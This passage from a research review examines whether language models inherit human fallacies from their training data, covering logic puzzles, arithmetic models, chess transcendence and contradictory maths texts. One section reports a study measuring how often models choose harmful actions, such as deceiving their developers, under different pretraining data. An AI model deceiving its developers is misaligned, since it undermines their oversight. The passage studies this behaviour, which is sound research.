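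They also did not change how much fallacious reasoning the text contained. A bias from pretraining could therefore have been copied from fallacious passages, learned as part of a process that also produces correct judgments, or produced by a shortcut. Song and colleagues go beyond what the experiment tested when they cite it as evidence that models inherit biases from pretraining data because human language reflects cognitive errors.

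The clustering method is also poorly suited to finding fallacies that all models learn from people, because it measures differences between models. A bias that OLMo and T5 share equally would not help to separate them. For example, 11 of the 12 new models had a positive score for the framing effect, the same direction as in people. If OLMo and T5 both learned this bias from human text, the clustering would show little sign of it.

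Biases that differ between the models can be hard to explain as learned from people. OLMo and T5 both trained mostly on human writing, but their belief-valid scores had opposite signs. Differences in their training text might be the cause, but differences in design or training method are at least as plausible.

### Changing the pretraining text

Separating the effects of training text from those of model design requires training several models from scratch. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes training three model designs on each of three datasets to study bias in general text and in opioid prescribing. The same setup could show whether a fallacy comes from the text or the design.

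In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) kept the design fixed and varied the training text about AI systems. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each using about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Then they asked the models to choose between a safe and a harmful action in scenarios where an AI might, for example, deceive its developers.

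| Pretraining text | Harmful choices before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% extra text showing AI behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% extra text showing AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra documents described situations similar to those in the test. On questions from other sources, good examples still reduced harmful choices from 40 to 6 percent, but bad examples had no effect. All four models then received identical fine-tuning and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the model trained on extra good examples made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on extra bad examples also made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Pretraining text can therefore still affect a model's behavior after fine-tuning,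 but not always in the expected direction.

This is direct evidence that text can cause a tendency, which swapping instruction data could not provide, but it concerns how models expect an AI to act, not whether they reason correctly. A similar experiment on fallacies would remove or add fallacious passages while keeping everything else the same. Its result might be hard to interpret, as the 31 percent of harmful choices that remained after filtering shows. Some of those could come from discussions of AI that the filter missed and others from stories about people.

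Methods that need less compute can answer part of the question. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes training a pretrained model on extra documents and then adding the resulting weight change to the fine-tuned model, which avoids repeating the fine-tuning. Researchers could use this to test whether extra fallacious passages make a fallacy more common, but not whether the fallacy would survive without such passages, because the pretrained model has already learned from the ones in its original text.

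## Models trained only on correct examples

The surest way to keep human fallacies out of a model's training data is to generate the data with a program, which can produce millions of logic puzzles or sums with correct answers. If a model trained on this data still makes mistakes, it did not copy them from anyone. They may still differ from the mistakes people make, and several of the experiments did not test for this.

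### Logic puzzles with correct labels

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on puzzles about someone called Alice. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules ("If smart, evil"), then asks whether another adjective applies to her. The answer is "true" if that follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. The adjectives are arbitrary, so knowing about real people doesn't help. A puzzle has up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and takes up to six steps to solve.

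BERT can solve these puzzles in principle. Zhang and colleagues set its internal numbers by hand so that most of its layers each carried out one step of reasoning, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. So if a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, the cause must be what it learned.

They generated puzzles in two ways. In the rules-first method, a program picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives follow. In the answers-first method, the program decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle of this type, but not equally often.

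| Trained on | Tested on | Two-step puzzles correct | Six-step puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

BERT appeared to reason very well on puzzles generated by the method used for its training data, but not on puzzles from the other method, although both followed the same rules of logic. Training on both kinds together produced near-perfect scores on both. However, when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first method so that puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2 percent, where random guessing would get 50 percent.

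### Counting the rules

BERT had learned, among other things, that the answer is more often "true" for puzzles with more rules. This pattern is real, because an extra rule can create a new proof but can't undo an existing one. Among the rules-first puzzles, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of those with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80, so a model could get most 80-rule puzzles right by counting the rules, without any reasoning.

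To check that BERT relied on this, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On the balanced set's six-step puzzles, the model trained on the original set scored 88.3 percent, down from 95.5. A model trained on the balanced set scored 94.4 percent on the same puzzles. On six-step answers-first puzzles, it scored 68.1 percent, compared with 57.3 for the model trained on the original set.

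That is still poor, because other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions in a rule. Removing several clues at once is expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with a certain combination of clues have the same answer, balancing them means generating at least

1 ÷ (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles. For one combination of three clues, 99.1 percent of the answers were "true", so the team would have needed about 56 times as many.

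Correct labels did not prevent the shortcut because a label gives only the answer. The clue usually points to the right answer too, so following it improves the model's score during training. This is the same underdetermination problem as in the argument about human reasoning, except that here the alternative to valid logic is counting.

So models make errors even when their training data contains none, but nothing suggests that these are characteristic human fallacies. Zhang and colleagues did not test people. Someone who gave up on a puzzle with 80 rules might well guess "true", whereas people who commit the card fallacy think the queen follows.

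### Training on the steps as well

Models can learn better from worked reasoning than from answers alone, depending on how the reasoning is presented to them. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and then trained BART, a model of similar size, to write out a whole proof before its answer. BART still used shortcuts. The version trained on answers-first puzzles learned a new shortcut, treating puzzles that needed more steps as more likely to be false, and answered "false" too often on them.

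The team then trained BART to choose only the next rule to apply, while an ordinary program applied it and updated the list of facts. This system scored above 99.8 percent on every set, whichever one it had trained on. The total number of rules probably doesn't help much in choosing a single step. Some of the few remaining mistakes came from BART's earlier training on ordinary text, but these were not fallacies. For example, it wrote "courageous" where the rule used "fearless".

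A separate program isn't always necessary. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), models that learned to write out their steps were nearly perfect at judging whether a set of logical conditions could all hold at once, even when the test problems came from a different distribution. Some of those problems came in pairs that differed by a single symbol but had opposite answers, so statistical shortcuts would be of little help. However, the test problems had the same number of variables as the training problems.

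*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) went further with a simpler task, following a chain of links to its end. The model trained on problems of at most four steps, with a reward for the final answer, and then solved every test problem, including some that took 11 steps. The full title adds "but Only With the Right Data", and even error-free data can be the wrong data. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), three kinds of network were trained on correct examples that never applied "not" directly to an "or" statement. None could then solve "not (a or b)", which only requires making both a and b false. This error comes from a gap in the data and doesn't look human, since few people would struggle to understand "it isn't raining or snowing".

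### A shortcut that looks like a fallacy

Other shortcuts do produce human answers. Suppose a model learns from many arguments like this one: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore, Sam made dinner." Every argument is valid, but the model can complete each one by stating the half of the first sentence that is missing from the second. Given "Sam made dinner" as the second sentence, a model that uses this shortcut will conclude that Ann had lunch, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

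*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025), a position paper, argues that models trained only to continue text produce valid and invalid conclusions with the same circuits. It denies that the invalid ones are fallacies, because such a model never aimed at a valid conclusion. That is a fair warning against reading intentions into the output. But this report defines a characteristic human fallacy by the particular wrong answer given, so the objection doesn't settle whether models share people's errors.

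The paper's other example better distinguishes a shortcut from a human process. Its premises are that either Ann had lunch or Sam made dinner, and that Sam made dinner. The shortcut again gives "Ann had lunch". The erotetic theory does not, because "Sam made dinner" picks out the alternative about Sam, which doesn't mention Ann's lunch. Someone who takes "or" to mean "one but not both" would conclude that Ann did not have lunch. A model that makes this error as well as the first is probably completing a pattern. If it makes only the first, it is behaving more like a person.

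### A model that has seen only arithmetic

BERT and BART had both learned from ordinary text before they saw any puzzles. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, avoided this by training a small model from scratch on a million generated equations. With about 10 million parameters, it could read and write little besides numbers and arithmetic symbols. A typical equation is 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. Sums like this give the expected value of a gamble, which is each payoff multiplied by its probability and added up:

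EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The same arithmetic gives the present value of a delayed payment if a discount for waiting replaces the probability.

The team wanted each number to be as common in training as it is in life. It drew probabilities from Beta(0.27, 0.27), a distribution that matches how often English phrases describe each level of chance. About 60 percent of these probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent if all were equally likely. Amounts of money followed a pattern found in payments from British bank accounts, in which amounts near 10 are almost nine times as common as amounts near 100. A second dataset made all probabilities and amounts equally likely. Two more datasets matched the first two but gave the answers a plus or minus sign at random.

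The researchers gave the trained model the sums for two options that people had chosen between, and for the difference between the two options. For each sum, they recorded the 320 numbers in the model's last layer, which represent what the model has just read. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these numbers what proportion of people chose each option. The largest dataset had about 13,000 pairs of gambles. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained on problems not used for fitting.

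| Source of the prediction | Gambles | Smaller payment sooner or larger one later |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, lifelike numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic model, equally likely numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic model, lifelike numbers with random signs | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Same model without any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the choices as text | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

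Training on correct arithmetic made the model's internal representations much better at predicting human behavior. Using realistic frequencies added only one or two points, so they matter less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests.

The lifelike data had a clearer effect on how the model represented probabilities. Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal numbers for each probability to a single value and fitted the curve that Kahneman and Tversky use for human choices. On the fitted curve, a 5 percent chance counts as about 14 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 77 percent. People who overweight small chances like this may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The model trained on equally likely numbers showed less of this distortion. One plausible reason is that middling probabilities are rare in the lifelike data, so distinguishing 40 percent from 60 matters less for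 the model's accuracy.

### Predicting human choices without making them

These results don't show that the arithmetic model chooses as people do, because it never made any choices. The team fitted a regression to human choices, using 960 numbers for each problem. Such a method can find information that predicts people's behaviour even if the model doesn't use it. The untrained network, whose internal numbers were random, still explained a third of the variation in gambles.

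The model's answers were nearly always right. It gave the correct expected value an average probability of 97.8 percent on new sums with lifelike numbers, and 93.9 percent on new sums whose numbers were all equally likely. Someone who used it to calculate the expected value of each option and chose the higher would therefore almost always maximise expected value, which people often don't do. In the team's main analysis, which held out no problems for testing, the difference in expected value explained 31.6 percent of the variation in people's choices between gambles, while the model's internal numbers explained 70.8 percent.

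The gap is even clearer in Llama 3. In the same analysis, a regression on its internal numbers explained 66.2 percent of the variation, but the choices it made when asked explained only 14.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that biases in language models may come from the training task and numerical reasoning, with no need for human language. Their experiment supports that possibility, but a direct test would have the model itself choose between gambles and check whether its choices depart from expected value in the same direction as people's. Even if they did, preferring one gamble to another is not necessarily a fallacy.

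### Small networks and base rates

In other experiments, networks trained towards correct answers did make human-like errors. Suppose a medical test gives the right result 90 percent of the time, whether or not a patient has the disease. If between 40 and 60 percent of the patients in training have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 86 to 93 percent chance of having it. A network that ignores how common the disease is and always answers 90 percent will be wrong by at most about four points. But for a disease that only 1 percent of patients have, the right answer is about 8 percent, and the network would still answer 90 percent. This mistake, base-rate neglect, is a classic human fallacy.

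Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that people come to neglect base rates in much this way. On their theory, the brain learns a quick method that comes as close as possible, on average, to the correct probability. Because the method has limited capacity, it is most accurate on the problems it encounters most often. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network trained on probability problems reproduced many human biases when its middle layer was reduced to a single hidden unit, the smallest possible size. These included base-rate neglect and the opposite error, conservatism, which is giving new evidence too little weight.

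Which error develops depends on the problems used in training. Dasgupta, in *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, explains that base-rate neglect develops when the evidence is usually more informative than the base rates, and conservatism develops when the base rates are usually more informative. Practice affects people in the same way. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who repeatedly saw strong evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore the base rates, then made errors when base rates became important. People who trained on weak evidence and informative base rates made the opposite error.

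*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found a similar pattern in category learning. People and small networks sorted items that mostly followed a rule, with some exceptions, and received correct feedback after every trial. Early on, the networks applied the rule to the exceptions so consistently that their accuracy on those items fell to an average low of 34 percent, worse than guessing. People did much the same. With more practice, both got better at the exceptions but somewhat worse at the rule.

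The networks made human-like errors without training on faulty examples, as the shared-process explanation requires. But they had not learned reasoning from people either, so their errors can't come from a human process hidden in the data. A simpler account is that limited learners, whether people or networks, settle on similar shortcuts when they face similar problems. This supports Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's claim that one process can produce both good judgments and fallacies, but it also gives another reason why models might share human fallacies.

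It is uncertain how far this extends to large language models. A network with a single hidden unit can learn only a very crude method, and its errors on exceptions shrank with training. A model with billions of parameters may have enough capacity to handle base rates properly, though it also needs that capacity for everything else people write about.

### Verified reasoning in larger models

No known study from 2025 or 2026 trains a language model only on generated, verified or filtered reasoning and then tests it for human fallacies. The closest work starts with models already trained on human text. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues removed the content effect by fine-tuning on correct syllogisms.

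Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on more than 10,000 invented situations, such as judging how strong a player is from a few match results. A program calculated how likely each answer was, and the models learned to match those probabilities. Before this training, Llama tended to favour multiples of ten. Afterwards its answers were closer to the calculated ones and agreed better with people's. Answers can therefore become more human-like without becoming more fallacious, since people's estimates in such cases may be fairly good. The team measured agreement with people but did not test whether the models shared people's characteristic errors.

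Training for mathematical reasoning usually makes models' choices less human-like. Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B instead made slightly more human-like choices, even though it moved towards maximising expected payoff, as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B did.

The experiments on contradictory mathematics texts described below also use an error-free corpus as a control. To test whether a model has learned a human process or a shortcut, researchers could train one model on people's correct solutions to ordinary problems and another on a program's solutions to the same problems, then check whether only the first commits human fallacies.

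## Chess players and simulated experts: when errors in the data cancel out

A model can be more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text, even though that text contains errors. This depends on whether the writers make the same errors. Suppose 40 of 100 writers answer a question correctly. A model that always gives the most common answer will be right if the other 60 split evenly over six wrong answers, but wrong if they all give the same wrong answer.

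More generally, let c be the share of writers who are right, and suppose the rest split evenly over m wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one if

c > 1 ÷ (m + 1)

If the writers who are wrong split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer is the most common once just over 14 percent of all writers give it. If they all give the same wrong answer, more than half of all writers need to be right. Independent errors, which differ from writer to writer, therefore tend to cancel when a model combines many writers. Characteristic human fallacies don't cancel because they are systematic errors, which many writers share or which follow one rule.

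### Low temperature as a vote

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. If the model has learned to give answer i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it produces that answer with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At temperature 1, this leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. For a perfect imitator of the 100 writers, lowering the temperature has opposite effects in the two cases:

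| Temperature | Right answers if the 60 split six ways | Right answers if the 60 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

*Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), describes low temperature as a majority vote among the people who produced the data. They proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't outperform its best source if every source is equally likely to answer each question. The imitator's average score is then the mean of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a low enough temperature, the imitator outperforms every source if the most common answers score better than the best source does. This can work even with a single source, such as someone who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random.

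### Chess players below a rating limit

To test this, the team trained small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model learned to predict the next character in a record and was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by those rated up to 1300, and a third on games by those rated up to 1500. The team then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

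At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 above an opponent should score about 93 percent of the points in their games. Both models exceeded the rating limit of their training data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

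Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move can still be the most common one.

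In one position from the paper, Black's queen can take a rook or a bishop, but White would then capture the queen. As the temperature falls, the model shifts to taking a pawn safely instead. The vote helps here because neither tempting capture had most of the probability. If most weak players had taken the rook, lowering the temperature would have made the model take it more often.

The team suggests that the gain disappeared at 1500 because a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who also makes random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is not of that kind. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the data became less varied as the rating limit rose. This fits the explanation, though it is only a trend across three datasets.

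Another possibility is that a network this small, playing from text alone, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever its data. Later results make that less likely. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that its newer chess model was about 363 rating points stronger than the model trained on players up to 1500, but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT. That puts Chess-GPT about 200 points above the model trained on players up to 1500. The two have about the same number of parameters and read the same kind of game record, so a network of this size can play better, although their training may have differed in more than the choice of players.

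If the team's explanation is correct, the weaknesses that remain at 1500 are mostly ones that players share, as people share a fallacy. This is still a guess, because nobody compared the model's remaining mistakes with its players' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning.

### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

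Chess players' errors are partly random and partly shared, and nobody knows in what proportion. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided this problem by using simulated experts and fictional facts. They replaced every name in a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, with a fictional one, so that no model could already know the answers. Each simulated expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts. For every other fact, a program replaced one of the names with a random name of the same type, such as one country with another, and the expert stated the false version as confidently as the true ones.

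The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20 percent, the same as a single expert's.

The model learned most of the truth even though 80 percent of what the experts believed was false. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones. The number of experts matters because a group of five may produce one right answer and four different wrong ones, leaving each answer with equal support.

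The program drew each expert's errors independently. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote can't be relied on to correct them.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows without limit, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance of meeting a question that each member is more likely to get wrong than right. The majority of a million writers with the habits of those in the invented corpus would still get its deceptive problems wrong.

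Even a weak connection between voters' errors greatly reduces the value of a large group. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, n voters are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, judged by how much their vote share varies. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Votes among language models show how large the problem can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

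Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily make a model's errors more independent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examined votes among several answers from the same model. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer but less varied, so a vote was less likely to correct those that remained. The paper doesn't claim a measurable loss from this, because there were also fewer problems left to correct.

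### When people write about what they know

A model can also do better than its sources through what Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. People write more about subjects they understand, so correct answers can be more common in what people write than in what they believe.

With two writers, the model can beat both at temperature 1 only if, on average over the test questions, the writer who is better at a question is also more likely to have written about it. Questions where the gap in skill is larger count more in this average, and meeting the condition isn't always enough for the model to beat both writers.

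Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from the two fields, each scores 50 percent. If both write equally about everything, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 also scores 50 percent. But if 90 percent of the text about law comes from the lawyer and 90 percent of the text about cryptography from the cryptographer, the imitator scores

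0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

It beats both of them without a lower temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both are equally likely to answer each question.

In principle, selection in who writes can overcome a mistake that most people make. If 85 percent of people get the Linda problem wrong, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, the other 15 percent would each have to write, on average, more than 5.7 times as much about it for the right answer to be more common. That is plausible for a famous puzzle, because most people who write about it are explaining the answer.

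The assumption that people write less about things they get wrong is harder to believe for the conjunction fallacy in everyday writing. A lawyer usually knows that they aren't an expert in cryptography and doesn't write about it. But someone who commits the conjunction fallacy while predicting an election doesn't notice the error, so they have no reason to write less. This could help explain why some models solve the original Linda problem but fail on new problems with the same logic.

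To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert some areas of expertise. An expert who is right about a share s of the facts in a cluster writes down each of those facts with probability

αs + (1 − α)

With α = 1, experts never write about clusters where they know nothing, while with α = 0.8 they include 20 percent of the facts that come up from such clusters. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, models trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy if α was high, and accuracy rose consistently with α.

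The team presents this as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but the experiment as described doesn't include any. Each expert's false beliefs are again random replacements, so some of the accuracy may come from errors cancelling out. A stricter test would give all the non-experts the same false belief about each fact.

A third way is to combine what different people know. The team fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it questions that each required two facts, where no single expert knew both. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with about 20 percent for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly.

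This is the only one of the three ways that could work on a problem that every writer gets wrong. A model might learn from a textbook that a combination of two events can't be more probable than either event alone, and from other text what bank tellers and feminists are. It could then combine these to solve a problem like Linda's. But a model can have the knowledge it needs and not use it, as often happens with people who have studied statistics.

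### Learning from solutions with wrong answers

So far, each wrong answer has counted as a single vote for an error. But a written solution contains many steps, and most of them may be right even if the final answer is wrong.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on solutions to maths problems. Some were correct solutions written by people. Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google, wrote the others, which the team sorted by whether the final answer was right. The table shows the best accuracy each fine-tuned model reached on new problems.

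| Model and type of problem | Trained on people's solutions | Trained on Gemma's solutions with wrong answers | Trained on Gemma's solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, competition maths | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reaching a target number by arithmetic | No human solutions | 21% | 38% |

On school maths, Llama scored higher after fine-tuning on solutions that all ended in wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct human solutions. The human solutions were a weak baseline, since Llama also scored 39 percent without fine-tuning when the prompt included four solved examples. On the number puzzle, where one wrong operation ruins the result, fine-tuning on solutions with right answers worked far better.

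Style is part of the explanation. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions without changing their reasoning, the small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 17 to 20 percent. Chandra and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own.

The wrong solutions were also often nearly right. In one problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, and half the sugar in one bag spills. The solution correctly works out that each bag held 6 kilos and that 3 are left in the torn one, but then counts the three undamaged bags as 3 kilos each and gets 12 kilos instead of 21. The team checked ten wrong solutions by hand and found that six had only minor problems. They also checked ten solutions with right answers, four of which contained faulty reasoning.

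Training on solutions with no sound reasoning hurt performance. The team had the larger model write deliberately absurd solutions, such as a calculation that multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons. The small Gemma model scored 18 percent on competition maths when these made up a quarter of the training data, and 8 percent when they made up all of it. It had scored 12 percent before any fine-tuning.

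These results suggest that a model can train on text containing wrong answers without inheriting the errors. But mistakes like the one about sugar vary from solution to solution, whereas a fallacy repeats the same bad step. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single consistent algebra mistake with its steps written out. The models learned the mistake and also applied it where it didn't belong. The experiments on contradictory mathematics texts, described below, compare the two kinds of error directly.

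The hand-checked solutions also show why it is hard to remove fallacies by deleting passages with wrong conclusions. Doing so would discard a lot of sound reasoning and keep bad reasoning that ends in a right answer.

### Imitating a student's mistake

We might expect a model that has learned how people go wrong to reproduce their mistakes on request. Ross and Andreas (2025) tested this in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, using multiple-choice questions from school mathematics. They described a misconception to a model and asked which answer a student who held it would choose. For example, a student who thinks the range of a list is its largest number will say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17. The correct answer is 27, the difference between the largest and smallest numbers.

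GPT-4.1 solved 92.4 percent of the questions but chose the mistaken student's answer only 66.3 percent of the time. The figures were 85.0 and 64.1 percent for GPT-4o, and 74.1 and 40.6 percent for GPT-3.5. All three models are now out of date.

Models also often fail to stay in the role. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play a student who had just given a wrong answer, then gave them feedback from a teacher. A student who gets 182 − 125 = 63 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger needs to be taught borrowing, and feedback about a different mistake should not help much. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the correct answer 91 percent of the time when the feedback addressed the right misconception, 89 percent when it addressed a different one, and 73 percent when it said only that the answer was wrong. The prompt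 included the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer the misconception. Even so, it seems to have mostly solved the problem again instead of reasoning as the student would.

This is evidence against the idea that finished models simply reproduce whatever reasoning people would use. It is weaker evidence on whether they have inherited fallacies, because imitating a mistake is different from making one. Someone who falls for the Linda problem doesn't know they are making a mistake, and might be poor at imitating other people's mistakes. Fine-tuning also rewards models for correct answers, which may make it harder for them to give a wrong one on purpose.

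The mistakes models make when asked for the correct answer are better evidence. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from biology to reading comprehension, with records of students' answers. When the smallest models answered wrongly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer about half the time. Larger models did so up to 59 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it 33 percent of the time.

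The errors that remain in models are not random and overlap with the errors that students share, as we would expect if independent errors had cancelled out during training and systematic ones had not. But the wrong options in a good multiple-choice question are designed to be plausible, so a model that is partly able to solve the question may choose the same wrong option as students without having learned the mistake from people.

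## Contradictory mathematics texts: which errors a model keeps

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly compares independent and systematic errors. Krestnikov generated mathematics texts that solve each problem once correctly and once wrongly, and trained language models on them from scratch. The models ranged from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and by November Krestnikov had replaced its main measure and withdrawn some of its claims.

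The problems cover arithmetic, algebra, equations and derivatives. In some texts the wrong solutions contain random errors, so seeing one mistake doesn't help predict the next. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. One rule replaces a × b with a × (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40. A model that learns this rule can predict the wrong answer to any multiplication.

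### Why 50 percent means no preference

Krestnikov at first relied on a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and a wrong solution of the same problem. On this test, models seemed to favor correct solutions unless the errors were consistent. With random errors, the correct solution was more probable in 83 percent of pairs for the smallest model and 89 percent for a model with 86 million parameters. With a consistent false rule, it was more probable in about half of the pairs.

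But this test favours the correct solution whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose half of the training text about a problem gives the correct solution and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A perfect imitator gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, so it wins every comparison, although the imitator has only reproduced the frequencies in the text.

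The revised paper instead compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones that the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

For the perfect imitator, the correct solution's share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent, however many wrong solutions there are. A share above 50 percent means the model favours the correct solution more than its training text does.

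The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for the model with 86 million parameters, trained on random errors.

| Measure | Result | Points above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share against every possible wrong solution | 59.0% | 9.0 |
| Share against one wrong solution | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Pairs in which the correct solution is more probable | 87.4% | 37.4 |

The older measures overstate the preference by a factor of three to four. The remaining nine-point preference is probably real, since a second, independent set of texts gave 59.4 percent. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference on the main texts.

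The pairwise test is still relevant to a model that always gives its most probable answer. As in the vote among chess players, the correct solution only has to be more probable than each wrong one separately.

### A false rule the models did not reject

The correct solution's share against a consistent false rule was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to differences in solution length. A model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece, so an imperfect model tends to lose a little more probability on a longer solution. Apart from this length effect, the models reproduced the false rule about as often as the true one.

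When Krestnikov trained models without the false rules, the larger ones scored above 96 percent. The near-even split therefore came from the false text rather than from difficulty with the mathematics.

A wrong answer can also be predictable when there are several false rules, if something in the problem determines which one applies. Krestnikov compared texts from which a model could learn which rule applies with texts from which it couldn't, and scored the same wrong solutions in both cases. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55 percent when the choice of rule couldn't be learned and between 43 and 45 percent when it could.

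Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the wrong one that the chosen rule produced. Suppose the correct solution has 43 percent of the probability. The wrong solutions together have the other 57 percent, and the one from the chosen rule has less than 43, so the wrong solutions that the problem had ruled out must have more than 14 percent between them. The models had therefore only partly learned which rule applied.

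Human fallacies have this kind of structure. The mistake changes with the problem, but in a way that a model could learn. In the card problem, people told there is an ace wrongly conclude that there is a queen, and people told there is a king would wrongly conclude that there is a jack.

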